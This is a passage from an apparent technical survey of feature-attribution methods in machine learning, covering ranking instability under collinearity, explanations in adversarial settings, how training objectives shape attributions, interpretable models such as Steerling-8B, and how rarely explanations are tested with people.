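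Caraker and colleagues argue that the assumption holds when correlated features are interchangeable and random training treats them symmetrically, so that each ranks higher half the time. Correlation alone does not guarantee this, because correlated features of unequal importance may never swap order. In a set of Lending Club loans, three pairs of features had correlations of 0.50 to 0.86, and none had an unstable order. The paper's title therefore overstates the result by claiming that no ranking works "under collinearity".

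The scores in the paper are averages over a dataset, but the proof also works for the scores of a single decision. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the scores of 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties where features are interchangeable. This gives up completeness and describes what models of this kind tend to rely on. In the example with two equal columns, averaging (2, 0) and (0, 2) gives (1, 1), which is true of neither classifier, so it misdescribes whichever one refused an applicant.

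Most of the paper's measurements come from tree models. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 tree models on each and counted a pair of features as unstable if more than 10% of the models ranked the two in the opposite order from the majority. They found at least one unstable correlated pair in 68% of the datasets. In a simulated lending experiment, 43% of refused applicants would have received a different main reason from another of the 25 tree models, which is a problem for the credit notices discussed earlier.

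The evidence on neural networks is much thinner. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 small networks on measurements of breast tumours and ranked the 30 features with KernelSHAP. Of the 435 pairs of features, 380 (87%) were unstable, compared with 162 (37%) for trees. Two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 40% of the networks. To estimate the sampling error, they also explained one fixed network 20 times. Only 11% of the pairs were unstable with 50 background rows and 4% with 200, so most of the instability came from differences between the networks.

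However, each training run also used a different split between training and test data. When Caraker and colleagues kept the data fixed for the tree models, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102, so the 87% may be too high as well. They also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, five times on film reviews, and found that the order of attention weights was unstable for 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs. They call this result preliminary, since attention weights are not SHAP scores and the theorem's correlated groups do not carry over neatly to words.

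### When provider and recipient have opposed interests

A developer looking for faults can manage this ambiguity by trying several methods and testing what they suggest. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that the ambiguity is much more serious when the parties have conflicting interests, such as a bank and an applicant it has refused.

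Bordt and colleagues argue that an explanation can serve the purposes of European transparency rules, such as building trust and enabling people to contest a decision, only if it is true. But a complicated classifier, in their view, has no single true reason for a decision, only many defensible explanations. The provider chooses among these and has little incentive to choose one that invites a challenge. It can also deliberately shape explanations to suit itself. If a loan applicant's expert produces a different attribution from the bank's, that does not refute the bank's, and a judge has no principled way to decide between them.

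Attributions can also vary with the choice of classifier. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear model and a random forest on a diabetes dataset, and the two agreed on 94% of predictions. Even when both models made the same prediction for a person, their SHAP attributions could differ considerably.

Bordt and colleagues then consider an independent examiner. To check whether an attribution describes the classifier at all, the examiner must be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. With that access, the examiner could test the classifier directly, for instance by comparing how it treats different groups in a dataset the examiner chooses. They conclude that this access makes the provider's attribution redundant.

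That conclusion is convincing for an examiner looking for discrimination, though Bordt and colleagues accept that researchers still need to establish what such tests can reveal. It helps individual applicants less, because they usually cannot query the classifier. Whether anyone can contest an attribution also depends on how much discretion the rules leave the provider. If a regulator fixed the method, the baseline and the output to be explained, an examiner could repeat the calculation and expose a false result. But the provider would still choose the classifier, and equally accurate classifiers can yield different explanations. Bordt and colleagues, writing when the EU's AI Act was still a draft, conclude that a society unwilling to allow the provider any discretion would have to forbid black-box classifiers for such decisions and require readable or otherwise constrained models.

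## Why does it matter what the classifier was trained to do?

Developers usually train a classifier by minimising cross-entropy, which is −log P_c averaged over the training examples, where P_c is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. This loss rewards only correct labels, which can make an attribution misleading for three reasons. The classifier never learns what a missing feature means, the loss does not determine the logits that most attribution methods explain, and the label may not be what the user wants to know about.

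### What does a missing feature mean?

Ordinary training data contain no inputs with features removed, so the loss does not constrain the classifier's output on such inputs. This causes the off-distribution problem in removal tests and also affects occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients.

Suppose two networks agree on every real photograph, and both give one photo a 0.95 probability of "husky". Greying out the dog's head lowers the probability to 0.90 in one network and 0.20 in the other, so occlusion scores the head at 0.05 for the first network and 0.75 for the second. Each score correctly measures how that network responds to a grey patch. But the user probably wanted to know how much the network relies on the head, and the network's response to grey may be an accident of training.

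A classifier can learn to handle missing values if its training data include them, for example, if some loan applicants left the income field blank. But it may learn that applicants who leave the field blank default more often, and so treat a blank as evidence of risk rather than as missing information.

### Different logits, same probabilities

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a logit of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 7 and 5 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If the photograph shows a cat, the cross-entropy is 0.13 either way, so training does not favor one pair over the other.

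Attribution methods that explain a single logit can distinguish them. Here are two networks that produce these logits when x₁ (a pointed ear) and x₂ (a patch of sky) are both 1:

| Network | Logit for "cat" | Logit for "dog" | Gradient × input for "cat": ear, sky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2x₁ | 0 | 2, 0 |
| B | 2x₁ + 5x₂ | 5x₂ | 2, 5 |

The networks give identical probabilities for every input. In network B, the sky gets the highest attribution score for "cat", even though changing the sky never changes the probability of "cat".

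Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) state in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding any function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged, but adds the derivative of g to every logit's gradient. A gradient map for a single logit could therefore show almost anything.

In practice, such maps often show recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a logit also acts as a rough measure of how typical an image is of its class. The gradient of the "cat" logit would then show what makes the image more typical of cats, which is not necessarily what separates cats from dogs. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra loss term that made the logits better measures of typicality. Gradients from these networks were better at identifying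 pixels that could be removed without reducing accuracy. They even identified such pixels for an ordinary network better than that network's own gradients did. The result supports the hypothesis, but they do not explain why ordinary training would produce logits that measure typicality.

Shifts shared by all logits also occur in trained networks. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) found that changing an image's brightness shifted the logits of a network trained to resist adversarial changes.

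### Changing only the last layer

In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) measured how much this freedom affects attributions. They froze networks that had already learned to represent images and trained only a new final layer, or head, to assign the class labels.

They first built two equivalent heads by adding the same vector to every class's weights. This shifts all the logits for an image by the same amount, so the two heads always give the same probabilities. They then explained both with LRP and scored the maps with the grid pointing game, in which attribution spread evenly over a 2 × 2 grid scores 25%. One head scored 65.7% and the other 11.9%.

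They next replaced cross-entropy with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

Loss = −log σ(S_c) − Σ_{k≠c} log(1 − σ(S_k)), where σ(S) = 1/(1 + exp(−S))

For a photograph of a cat, logits of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog" now give a loss of 0.82, and logits of 7 and 5 give 5.01. The second value is larger because the loss penalises a high "dog" logit even when the "cat" logit is higher. The table shows the average grid scores for LRP on ImageNet, using frozen ResNet-50 networks. CLIP learned from captioned images, and the other three networks learned from images without labels.

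| Frozen network | Cross-entropy head | Binary cross-entropy head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| MoCov2 | 50% | 80% |
| DINO | 52% | 92% |

The choice of loss affected the attributions more than the frozen network's training method did. Integrated Gradients and LIME also improved, but Grad-CAM and gradient × input did not do so consistently on standard networks. For transformers, the two kinds of head differed in accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, and one attribution method gained 4 to 16 points on the grid test.

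The grid test probably exaggerates the benefit for ordinary photographs. On a transformer trained with labels, the same method's score rose from 34% to 50% on grids. It rose by less than two points when Gairola and colleagues instead measured how much of the attribution fell inside a box drawn around the object in a single photograph.

LRP can also get a low grid score while describing the head correctly. In network B, the sky raises the "cat" logit by 5, so giving it a score of 5 is accurate. But a user looking at the map wants to know why the network chose "cat", and the "cat" logit alone does not determine that choice.

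### Explaining the difference between two logits

One remedy keeps the classifier as it is and explains S_cat − S_dog instead of S_cat. Any shift shared by both logits then cancels, and both networks in the example give 2 for the ear and 0 for the sky. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove this for HiResCAM, whose maps add up to the logit when the head has no constant term. Subtracting one class's map from another's removes the arbitrary shift, and the differences determine the probabilities exactly:

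P_c = 1 / Σ_k exp(−(S_c − S_k))

They also conclude that a region scoring zero in every such difference has no influence on the prediction. This is true of a cell in the final feature map, but not necessarily of the corresponding patch of the photograph, because each cell also depends on surrounding pixels.

Explaining the probability has a similar effect. Its derivative is a weighted sum of differences between logit derivatives:

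∂P_c/∂x_i = P_c Σ_k P_k (∂S_c/∂x_i − ∂S_k/∂x_i)

Both example networks give 0.21 for the ear and 0 for the sky. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same relationship for Grad-CAM maps before the final ReLU.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, tested a method that subtracts the maps of rival classes from the target's map, giving more weight to likelier rivals. They used a network that identifies bird species, on photographs where the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the regions with positive scores, or only those with negative scores, and blurred the rest. The table shows how the probability divided between the top two classes when Grad-CAM supplied the scores:

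| Class explained | Original photograph | Positive regions kept: single logit, contrast | Negative regions kept: single logit, contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most likely | 0.71 | 0.75, 0.86 | 0.43, 0.27 |
| Second most likely | 0.29 | 0.46, 0.76 | 0.40, 0.20 |

Keeping only the evidence against a class should lower its share. The single-logit map instead raised the second most likely class's share from 0.29 to 0.40, while the contrast lowered it to 0.20. The test measures competition between two classes, so it favours a method designed to explain that competition, but users often want this explanation.

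The remedy works less well when the classifier is nearly certain. If the probability of "cat" is 0.9999, P_c and P_k multiply to about 0.0001 and the derivative almost disappears. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) therefore suggests that Grad-CAM may do better with logits, although it generally favours probabilities. A difference between logits avoids this problem, but the user has to choose the rival class, and the explanation for "cat rather than dog" can differ from the one for "cat rather than fox".

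Cancelling the shift also does not make derivatives reliable in general. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a tiny, rapid wave to the loss can change its slope greatly. For example, a wave of height 0.001 can change the slope by 1 if it oscillates fast enough.

The problem does not arise for the loan classifier discussed earlier. Its log-odds of default already equal the difference between two logits.

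### When the label is not the question

A perfectly accurate attribution can still mislead a user who has a different question in mind. Suppose a laboratory reading x₁ is the sum of a disease signal (+1 for ill patients, −1 for healthy ones) and random noise, while a second reading x₂ contains only the same noise. The classifier f = x₁ − x₂ cancels the noise and classifies every patient correctly.

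For an ill patient whose noise is −3, x₁ is −2 and x₂ is −3, so the output is −2 − (−3) = 1. With a zero baseline, the contributions are −2 for x₁ and +3 for x₂. These scores are faithful to the classifier, since setting x₂ to zero would change the output to −2 and the diagnosis to "healthy". But a doctor looking for signs of disease would conclude that x₂ was the main sign and that x₁ was evidence against illness, even though x₂ is unrelated to the disease, which affects only x₁.

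Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a more realistic example, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a classifier may need the patient's age to interpret the reading.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated the attributions that common methods produce in a slightly more general version of the example, where the noise in the two features is correlated but not identical. Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all assign importance to the suppressor. In some cases, the best possible linear classifier gives the suppressor more than twice the weight of the informative feature, so looking only at the top-ranked features would not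 filter it out.

Methods that also use the training data can give the suppressor a score of zero. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the classifier's output:

φ_j = Cov(x_j, f(x))

In the disease example, this gives 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Those scores correctly show which reading is associated with the disease, but a developer who removed x₂ because it scored 0 would ruin the classifier.

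Haufe and colleagues argue that attributions can serve their usual purposes only if a non-zero score guarantees that the feature is statistically associated with the label. They criticise removal tests because scores that credit suppressors pass them. This is a good reason not to use such tests to validate signs of disease, but the tests correctly show that the classifier relies on x₂. The requirement is also too strict for some interactions. If the label is 1 exactly when two random yes-or-no features differ, neither feature alone is associated with the label. Both would then have to score zero, although together they determine the label. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that non-linear cases need clearer definitions.

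The choice of intervention also matters here. Editing x₂ in the patient's record changes the output, but changing the noise itself does not, because x₁ and x₂ move together and their difference stays the same. Haufe and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in hiring. If a classifier gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex, an auditor cannot tell from the score alone whether the classifier is exploiting that attribute or using it to remove the effect of sex from another column.

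Shortcuts create the opposite problem because they rely on spurious features that do predict the label in the training data. In one bird dataset, every waterbird in the training photographs appears by water and every landbird on land. Setpal and Liu found that a ResNet-50 was 98% accurate when the test backgrounds followed this pattern and 41% accurate when they were swapped. A faithful attribution for such a network should highlight the background. That would help a developer looking for faults, but not someone who wants to learn which parts of a bird distinguish the two groups.

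Users also tend to think in concepts, while the scores are assigned to pixels. If a user asks whether the network used the shape of a bird's beak, a map that highlights the beak doesn't show whether its shape, its colour or its outline against the sky mattered. Scoring concepts directly would help only if the concepts were named accurately. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal variable named "sports" that also encodes gender. The variable's score could correctly predict the effect of changing it, but users couldn't tell from the name that the change also involved gender.

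### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, a company that builds language models designed to be interpretable. They trace the failures of post-hoc methods to ordinary training, which optimises prediction without giving the model any structure that would make an explanation valid. In their definition, an attribution is faithful to a model, for a stated set of interventions, if it meets two conditions:

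- **Agreement:** the scores predict how the output will change under each intervention, to within a stated tolerance ξ. If Δ is the observed change and Δ̂ the predicted one, then |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ.
- **Validity:** training prepared the model for those interventions, for example by including inputs with missing words.

For example, the occlusion scores for min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) are faithful for interventions that remove a single feature, because they predict the effect of removing either one. They don't predict the effect of removing both, so they are not faithful for that intervention unless the tolerance is at least 1.

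Madsen and colleagues argue that gradients fail on agreement because users usually care about changes large enough to notice, and the network may not be close to linear over changes of that size. Occlusion and SHAP fail on validity when they replace features with values that did not appear in the network's training data.

Guide Labs has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but anyone can check the conditions without trusting the company. The conditions are useful because they require anyone who provides an attribution to state which changes it should predict and how accurately. But they do not close all three gaps. Madsen and colleagues define the change in terms of a single logit, so the scores for network B could meet both conditions even if the sky still had a score of 5 for "cat". A score for a suppressor could also meet them.

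### Can an ordinary classifier have a faithful explanation?

Madsen and colleagues accept that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle, but claim that ordinary training does not guarantee success. This qualification is important because a trained classifier responds in a definite way to any definite change. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this precise by treating a fixed network and a set of inputs as a causal model, in which questions about interventions have well-defined answers. For example, we can find the exact probability the network would give if certain pixels were grey by running it, whatever loss it was trained with.

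By this standard, a score can be true without validity. Occlusion can be faithful if its score is taken only as the effect of painting a patch grey, even though the training data contained no grey patches. Validity becomes necessary when someone interprets that effect as the result of losing the evidence in the patch.

Agreement is harder across many interventions. A classifier with 20 features has more than a million combinations of removed features, and 20 scores can predict all the effects only if the features do not interact. Ordinary training does not rule out interactions, but it sometimes produces functions that are simple enough. For instance, gradients did much better than chance on some of Bilodeau and colleagues' tabular networks. A user who cares about a particular kind of change can also make that change to a sample of inputs and compare the results with the predictions.

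Such a check helps to separate two kinds of failure that need different remedies. An explanation is unfaithful if its claim about the classifier is false. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found an apparent case of this in networks that distinguish cats from dogs. They trained some networks on photographs with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, some on photographs with the watermark equally often on both, and some on photographs without watermarks.

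The first group of networks learned the shortcut. They ranked a random dog above a random cat 92% of the time on similar photographs, but only 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Yet five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and LRP, highlighted the watermark however the network had been trained. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much attribution its area received, while the watermark's role in training explained at most 3%.

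Some of that attribution may have been correct, because watermarks also slightly reduced the accuracy of networks that had never seen them. Clark and colleagues also discarded the signs of the scores, which may have hidden some differences between the networks. But the maps did not show which networks had learned the shortcut, so a user who took them as evidence that a network relied on the watermark would have been misled. A better method, or directly comparing outputs with and without the watermark, could correct that mistake.

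The disease classifier needs a different remedy, because its attribution is faithful to the classifier but doesn't show whether x₂ is a sign of disease. A more accurate method would still give x₂ a contribution of 3 for the patient described above. The doctor instead needs to compare the values of x₂ in ill and healthy people.

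## Can a different training procedure improve fidelity?

Developers who control training can change the classifier instead of the attribution method. If the attributions then seem better, the scores may describe the new classifier more accurately than they described the old one. The classifier may have become simpler, so that one number per feature captures more of its behaviour. Or the maps may only look more convincing.

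### Training with missing words

The most direct way to train a classifier to handle missing features is to include examples with missing features in its training data. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* does this with RoBERTa, a language model pretrained to fill in masked words. Half of each batch of labelled texts stays intact. For each text in the other half, the program draws a masking rate between 0% and 100% and replaces that share of the words with a mask symbol.

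If a classifier is also trained on randomly masked texts, its cross-entropy on them is lowest when its output equals the probability of the class given the words still visible. Suppose a review reads "superb acting", and 60% of the reviews that consist of one unknown word and "acting" are positive. Masking "superb" should then lower the probability of "positive" to about 0.6. The occlusion score therefore measures the evidence lost with the word rather than an arbitrary reaction to an unfamiliar input. Because the masks are random, they carry no information about the label, unlike an income field that a loan applicant chose to leave blank.

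Training with masks did not reduce accuracy on intact texts on any of the 16 datasets, though it took up to about twice as many passes through the data. The larger version of RoBERTa sometimes failed to train stably on two artificial reasoning tasks. When every word was masked, ordinary classifiers did worse than always guessing the most common class, while classifiers trained with masks did about as well.

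The study measured fidelity by masking the highest-scoring words in steps, recomputing the scores each time, and comparing the loss of accuracy with the loss from random masking. On film-review sentences, the area between the two accuracy curves was 52 percentage points for occlusion, 32 for Integrated Gradients and −4 for gradient × input, which did worse than random masking. On one of the reasoning tasks, occlusion and Integrated Gradients both scored 40.

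The test masks words, just as occlusion does, so it may favour occlusion for the reason Han and colleagues identified. It also omits a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, because the measure would be invalid for a classifier that wasn't trained on masked text. The case that masked training makes attributions more faithful therefore rests mainly on the argument about what the output for a masked text means. That argument is convincing for occlusion but weaker for gradients. Masked training also does not remove interactions between words.

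### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs applied the same idea from the start of training to Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. The model generates text by choosing a word for each position from a fixed vocabulary, so it has a logit for every possible word, much as a classifier has one for every class. During training, a program draws a number t between 0 and 1, masks each word with probability t, and trains the model to restore the masked words. Occlusion scores for input words use the mask as the baseline.

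Guide Labs also added a concept layer just before the logits. The logit of a word y is then a sum:

ℓ_y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the remainder, which the concepts do not account for. For example, if a logit of 6 for "goal" consisted of 4 from "football", 1 from "journalism" and a remainder of 1, switching off "football" in this layer would lower the logit by exactly 4. An automated system labelled more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with over 33,000 concepts. Extra terms in the loss keep the concepts close to their labels and the remainder small. Without these terms, the remainder could make up nearly the whole prediction, and the sum would explain little even though it was exact.

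The explanation is exact only for the last step. Most of the network comes before the concept layer, and how that part turns words into concepts is as opaque as in any other model. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs acknowledge that they guarantee answers to specified questions, not an understanding of every part. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar weakness in older attention networks. Attention is a transparent weighted sum, but the items it adds up come from a black-box network that may already have mixed the words together.

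Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times more compute. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the concept layer, because the models also differ in their data and design. Guide Labs also trained a series of smaller models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of compute, which gives a better estimate of its effect. The layer made the models slightly worse, but the gap did not grow with scale, and the models predicted the concepts more accurately as compute increased.

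Madsen and colleagues also argue that a fixed concept library and a fixed baseline help when equally accurate models have different explanations. Explanations from every training run would at least use the same terms. The same concept could still get different scores in two runs.

### Smoother classifiers

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in the input, and its accuracy for larger changes depends on how quickly the gradient itself varies. If it varies by at most M per unit of distance, its prediction for a change of size d is wrong by at most Md²/2. For d = 0.1, that bound is 0.05 when M is 10 and 0.005 when M is 1. Training a classifier to be smoother, which lowers M, therefore makes gradient scores accurate for larger changes.

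Adversarial training is one way to attempt this. For each training example, it searches for the small change δ that does the most damage, and then adjusts the weights to reduce that damage:

minimise the average of max Loss(x + δ, label), with no |δ_i| larger than ε

The gradient maps of networks trained this way tend to show recognisable objects. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation. Real images vary in only some of the ways that a grid of pixels could vary, and ordinary training does not determine how a classifier responds to the other kinds of variation.

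If x₂ is 0 in every training image, the classifiers 2x₁ and 2x₁ + 5x₂ give identical outputs on the training data, but x₂ dominates the second's gradient map. Another way to make a classifier robust is to add a penalty of λ times the squared length of the gradient to the training loss. This penalty is 4λ for the first classifier and 29λ for the second, so the first has the lower total loss. Training can remove the weight on x₂ without reducing accuracy, but reducing the weight on x₁ makes the classifier worse at its task.

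Both gradients in this example are correct. The penalty changes the classifier by removing an arbitrary response, which leaves less to explain.

Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for vanishingly small noise, a classifier resists unnatural changes to its input if and only if its gradients point along natural ones. Their experiments suggest, but do not prove, that robust training produces such classifiers. On CIFAR-10, moderate robust training made networks less responsive to unnatural changes and left their response to natural ones roughly the same. Stronger robust training also reduced the response to natural changes, and accuracy dropped steeply.

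They also added a letter "A", unrelated to the label, to pictures of handwritten digits. An ordinary network already responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. This is evidence about what the classifiers use. The study's main measure is closer to plausibility, since it measures how visually similar the gradient maps are to those of an image generator.

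### Sharper maps and more trust

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combined adversarial training with a smoothing block. The block blurs the feature maps from an early layer, mixes them, and adds the result to the original maps. The researchers compared ordinary, adversarial and smoothed adversarial networks on three image datasets, using ROAD to measure fidelity. Each table cell lists the results for the three networks in that order, and higher is always better.

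| Images | Accuracy | ROAD, gradient | ROAD, Integrated Gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clothing | 89.9% / 79.9% / 80.3% | 0.22 / 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.32 / 0.31 / 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% / 80.5% / 80.8% | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.24 | 0.42 / 0.49 / 0.49 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 96.3% / 70.8% / 66.6% | 0.13 / 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.33 / 0.40 / 0.38 |

The gains in fidelity are modest and uneven, and achieving them lowers accuracy by 10 to 30 percentage points. Comparing these scores between networks is also risky, because a fragile network may lose accuracy quickly whichever pixels are removed, and the comparison includes no random scores to check for this.

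Adversarial training made the maps sparser and steadier under noise. Bhusal and colleagues report one drawback, that the maps changed more relative to the change in the logits. But this measure divides by the change in the logits, so a network whose logits hardly move can score badly even if its maps are fairly steady. Smoothing partly reversed this effect, although the ordinary networks still did best on this measure in all six main comparisons.

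Bhusal and colleagues then showed gradient maps for 20 clothing and CIFAR-10 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated on a five-point scale whether the maps gave enough information to understand the decision. The average rating was 2.08 for the ordinary network, 2.99 for the adversarial one and 3.33 for the smoothed one. Ratings of trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. When asked to choose the most comprehensible map, 58% picked the smoothed network's.

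Nobody tested whether the students' understanding was correct, for instance by asking them to predict the network's output. The trust ratings are a little worrying, because students put more trust in the maps from networks that were about ten percentage points less accurate. The training clearly made the maps look better to these students, but there is much less evidence that it made the maps more faithful to the network.

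### Telling the classifier what to ignore

Users sometimes know that a feature should not matter. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned this knowledge into a penalty on the gradient. In outline:

Loss = cross-entropy + λ Σ_i A_i (∂F/∂x_i)²

F is the classifier's output, and A_i is 1 if an expert has ruled out feature i for that input and 0 otherwise. Ross and colleagues report that the resulting classifiers generalised much better when training and test conditions differed. Better generalisation is stronger evidence than an improved map because it concerns the classifier's behaviour.

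A gradient map alone could mislead a developer who has penalised gradients to stop a classifier relying on a feature. For example, a watermark feature might be 1 when the mark is present and 0 when it is absent, and the classifier's output might jump from 0 to 1 as the feature passes 0.5. The gradient is 0 at both values, so the penalty is 0 and the map shows no reliance on the watermark, even though the watermark determines every decision. The developer therefore has to check the result some other way, such as by removing the mark.

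The approach also needs someone to mark the unwanted features. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) reports that the best-performing methods for preventing shortcuts use annotations that separate each input's core features from possible shortcuts, such as the background. These annotations take a lot of work, and they can't cover a shortcut that nobody suspects. Ross and colleagues have a second version that needs no annotations. It trains several classifiers with qualitatively different decision boundaries, which at least lets an expert choose among them.

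Sevillano, Luengo and Herrera (2024), in *X-SHIELD*, let the classifier's own gradients decide what it should do without. Their method divides each image into 64 squares, ranks them by the size of the gradient, and replaces a small share of the lowest-ranked squares with the image's average colour. It then adds a penalty for any difference between the output probabilities for the original image, P, and for the altered one, Q:

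Penalty = Σ_k (P_k − Q_k) log(P_k/Q_k)

If hiding the squares changes the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty is 0.08. Training therefore pushes the classifier to ignore the regions that are unimportant according to its gradient, which could make that part of the attribution more faithful.

Sevillano and colleagues tested X-SHIELD with two networks on each of seven image datasets. It gave higher accuracy than ordinary training in 13 of the 14 cases, by between 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points. Most of the X-SHIELD results are the best of several settings, so the gains are probably slightly overstated. Hiding random squares worked about as well. X-SHIELD gave higher accuracy in seven of 12 comparisons with random hiding, and the difference was not significant. The accuracy gain seems to come from hiding part of the image, regardless of that part's gradient.

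They also claim that X-SHIELD improves explanations, but they compared explanation quality only with random hiding, not with ordinary training. LIME explanations for X-SHIELD networks were more concise and varied less between runs. Both kinds of network scored close to the maximum on the two measures of local fidelity. In the statistical tests, random hiding did better at the harder task of predicting how the classifier behaves at the nearest input where its decision changes. Sevillano and colleagues suggest that random hiding teaches a network about more of the surrounding inputs. Random hiding, the simpler method, may be preferable for someone who wants to know what would change a decision.

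Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues describe another risk of training a classifier together with a separate network that explains it. The explaining network can learn to encode the prediction in the parts of the input it selects. For example, it might select a comma from every positive review and a full stop from every negative one. The classifier then needs only the punctuation, so its accuracy stays high and the selected text determines its output. But the explaining network now makes the actual decision, and that network is unexplained.

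### Networks that compute their own attribution

B-cos networks build the attribution into the arithmetic. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. A B-cos unit scales that sum by how well the input x lines up with the weights w:

output = (w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B−1), with w scaled to length 1

With B above 1, a unit responds strongly only if the input resembles its weights, so training encourages weights that look like patterns in the data. For any given input, the network's output equals a single weighted sum of the pixels. Each pixel's share of that sum is its attribution, and the shares add up exactly to the logit if the network has no added constants.

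Contributions that sum exactly to a model's output show how that output was computed, but not necessarily how it would change if a feature were removed. For example, a single B-cos unit with B = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4) has a weighted sum of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, so its output is 1.8, all of it credited to x₁. If x₂ falls to 0, the cosine rises to 1 and the output rises to 3. The second feature therefore has a contribution of 0 but a removal effect of −1.2. B-cos maps also look clearer because of the patterns in the weights, which is a separate advantage from their exactness.

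### Do existing classifiers still need post-hoc explanations?

The practical case for post-hoc attribution is that most companies do not design their own networks. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that firms assessing loans and insurance usually lack the expertise to build a custom interpretable model. In their view, such firms must choose between uncompetitive simple models and competitive off-the-shelf networks. Rudin would dispute that simple models are uncompetitive on tables with meaningful columns, but the claim is more plausible for images and text.

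Retraining also may not help explain past decisions, because it produces a different network. An explanation of the retrained network may not apply to the original network's refusal of an applicant last year. Attribution errors matter less when someone will check the result anyway. In drug discovery, researchers can use an attribution to choose which part of a genetic sequence to investigate, then check it with a laboratory experiment.

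Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, however, say that researchers repeatedly propose post-hoc methods and later find them unfaithful. They argue that without guarantees, nobody could recognise a faithful method even if one appeared. This goes too far, since users can test an attribution's predictions directly. But they have to repeat the test for each new classifier, and many will not. Convenience for the company is also not evidence that its explanations are true.

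Masked fine-tuning weakens the practical argument because it starts from an off-the-shelf network and changes only a step developers often take anyway. A company that already fine-tunes its own text classifier could adopt it, though training would perhaps take twice as long. An outside auditor, or a customer who can only send inputs to someone else's classifier, cannot do this.

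## Do attributions help people understand a classifier?

Even a perfectly faithful attribution is useless to someone who can't understand it. Testing whether people understand attributions requires experiments with people, and these are rare. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a publication database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They then read the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user interview" or "human feedback". Of these, 128 had tested an explanation on people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

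The true share is probably higher. The search looked for "human" or "user" just before words such as "test" or "evaluation", but not "study", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five tested explanations with users. The quality of the 128 is also a concern, because thirteen do not report how many people took part and many asked little more than whether participants found the method explainable.

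Measures of intelligibility vary in how much they can establish. Here they are from weakest to strongest:

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparsity, entropy, Gini index | How few features hold most of the score | Whether anyone understands the result |
| Ratings | How satisfied or trusting people feel | Whether they have understood anything |
| Identification | Whether people can name what a map highlights | Whether the classifier relied on it |
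| Simulatability | Whether people can predict the classifier's output | Whether they found its real rule |
| Error detection | Whether people can tell right outputs from wrong ones | Whether they learned this from the attribution or already knew |

### Short maps and high ratings

Sparsity is the share of features with a score at or near zero. Like LIME's complexity penalty, it rests on the assumption that people understand short explanations better. Entropy and the Gini index measure how concentrated the scores are. Let p_i be feature i's share of the total absolute score, with the d features sorted from the smallest share to the largest:

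Entropy = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

Gini index = Σ_i (2i − d − 1) p_i / d

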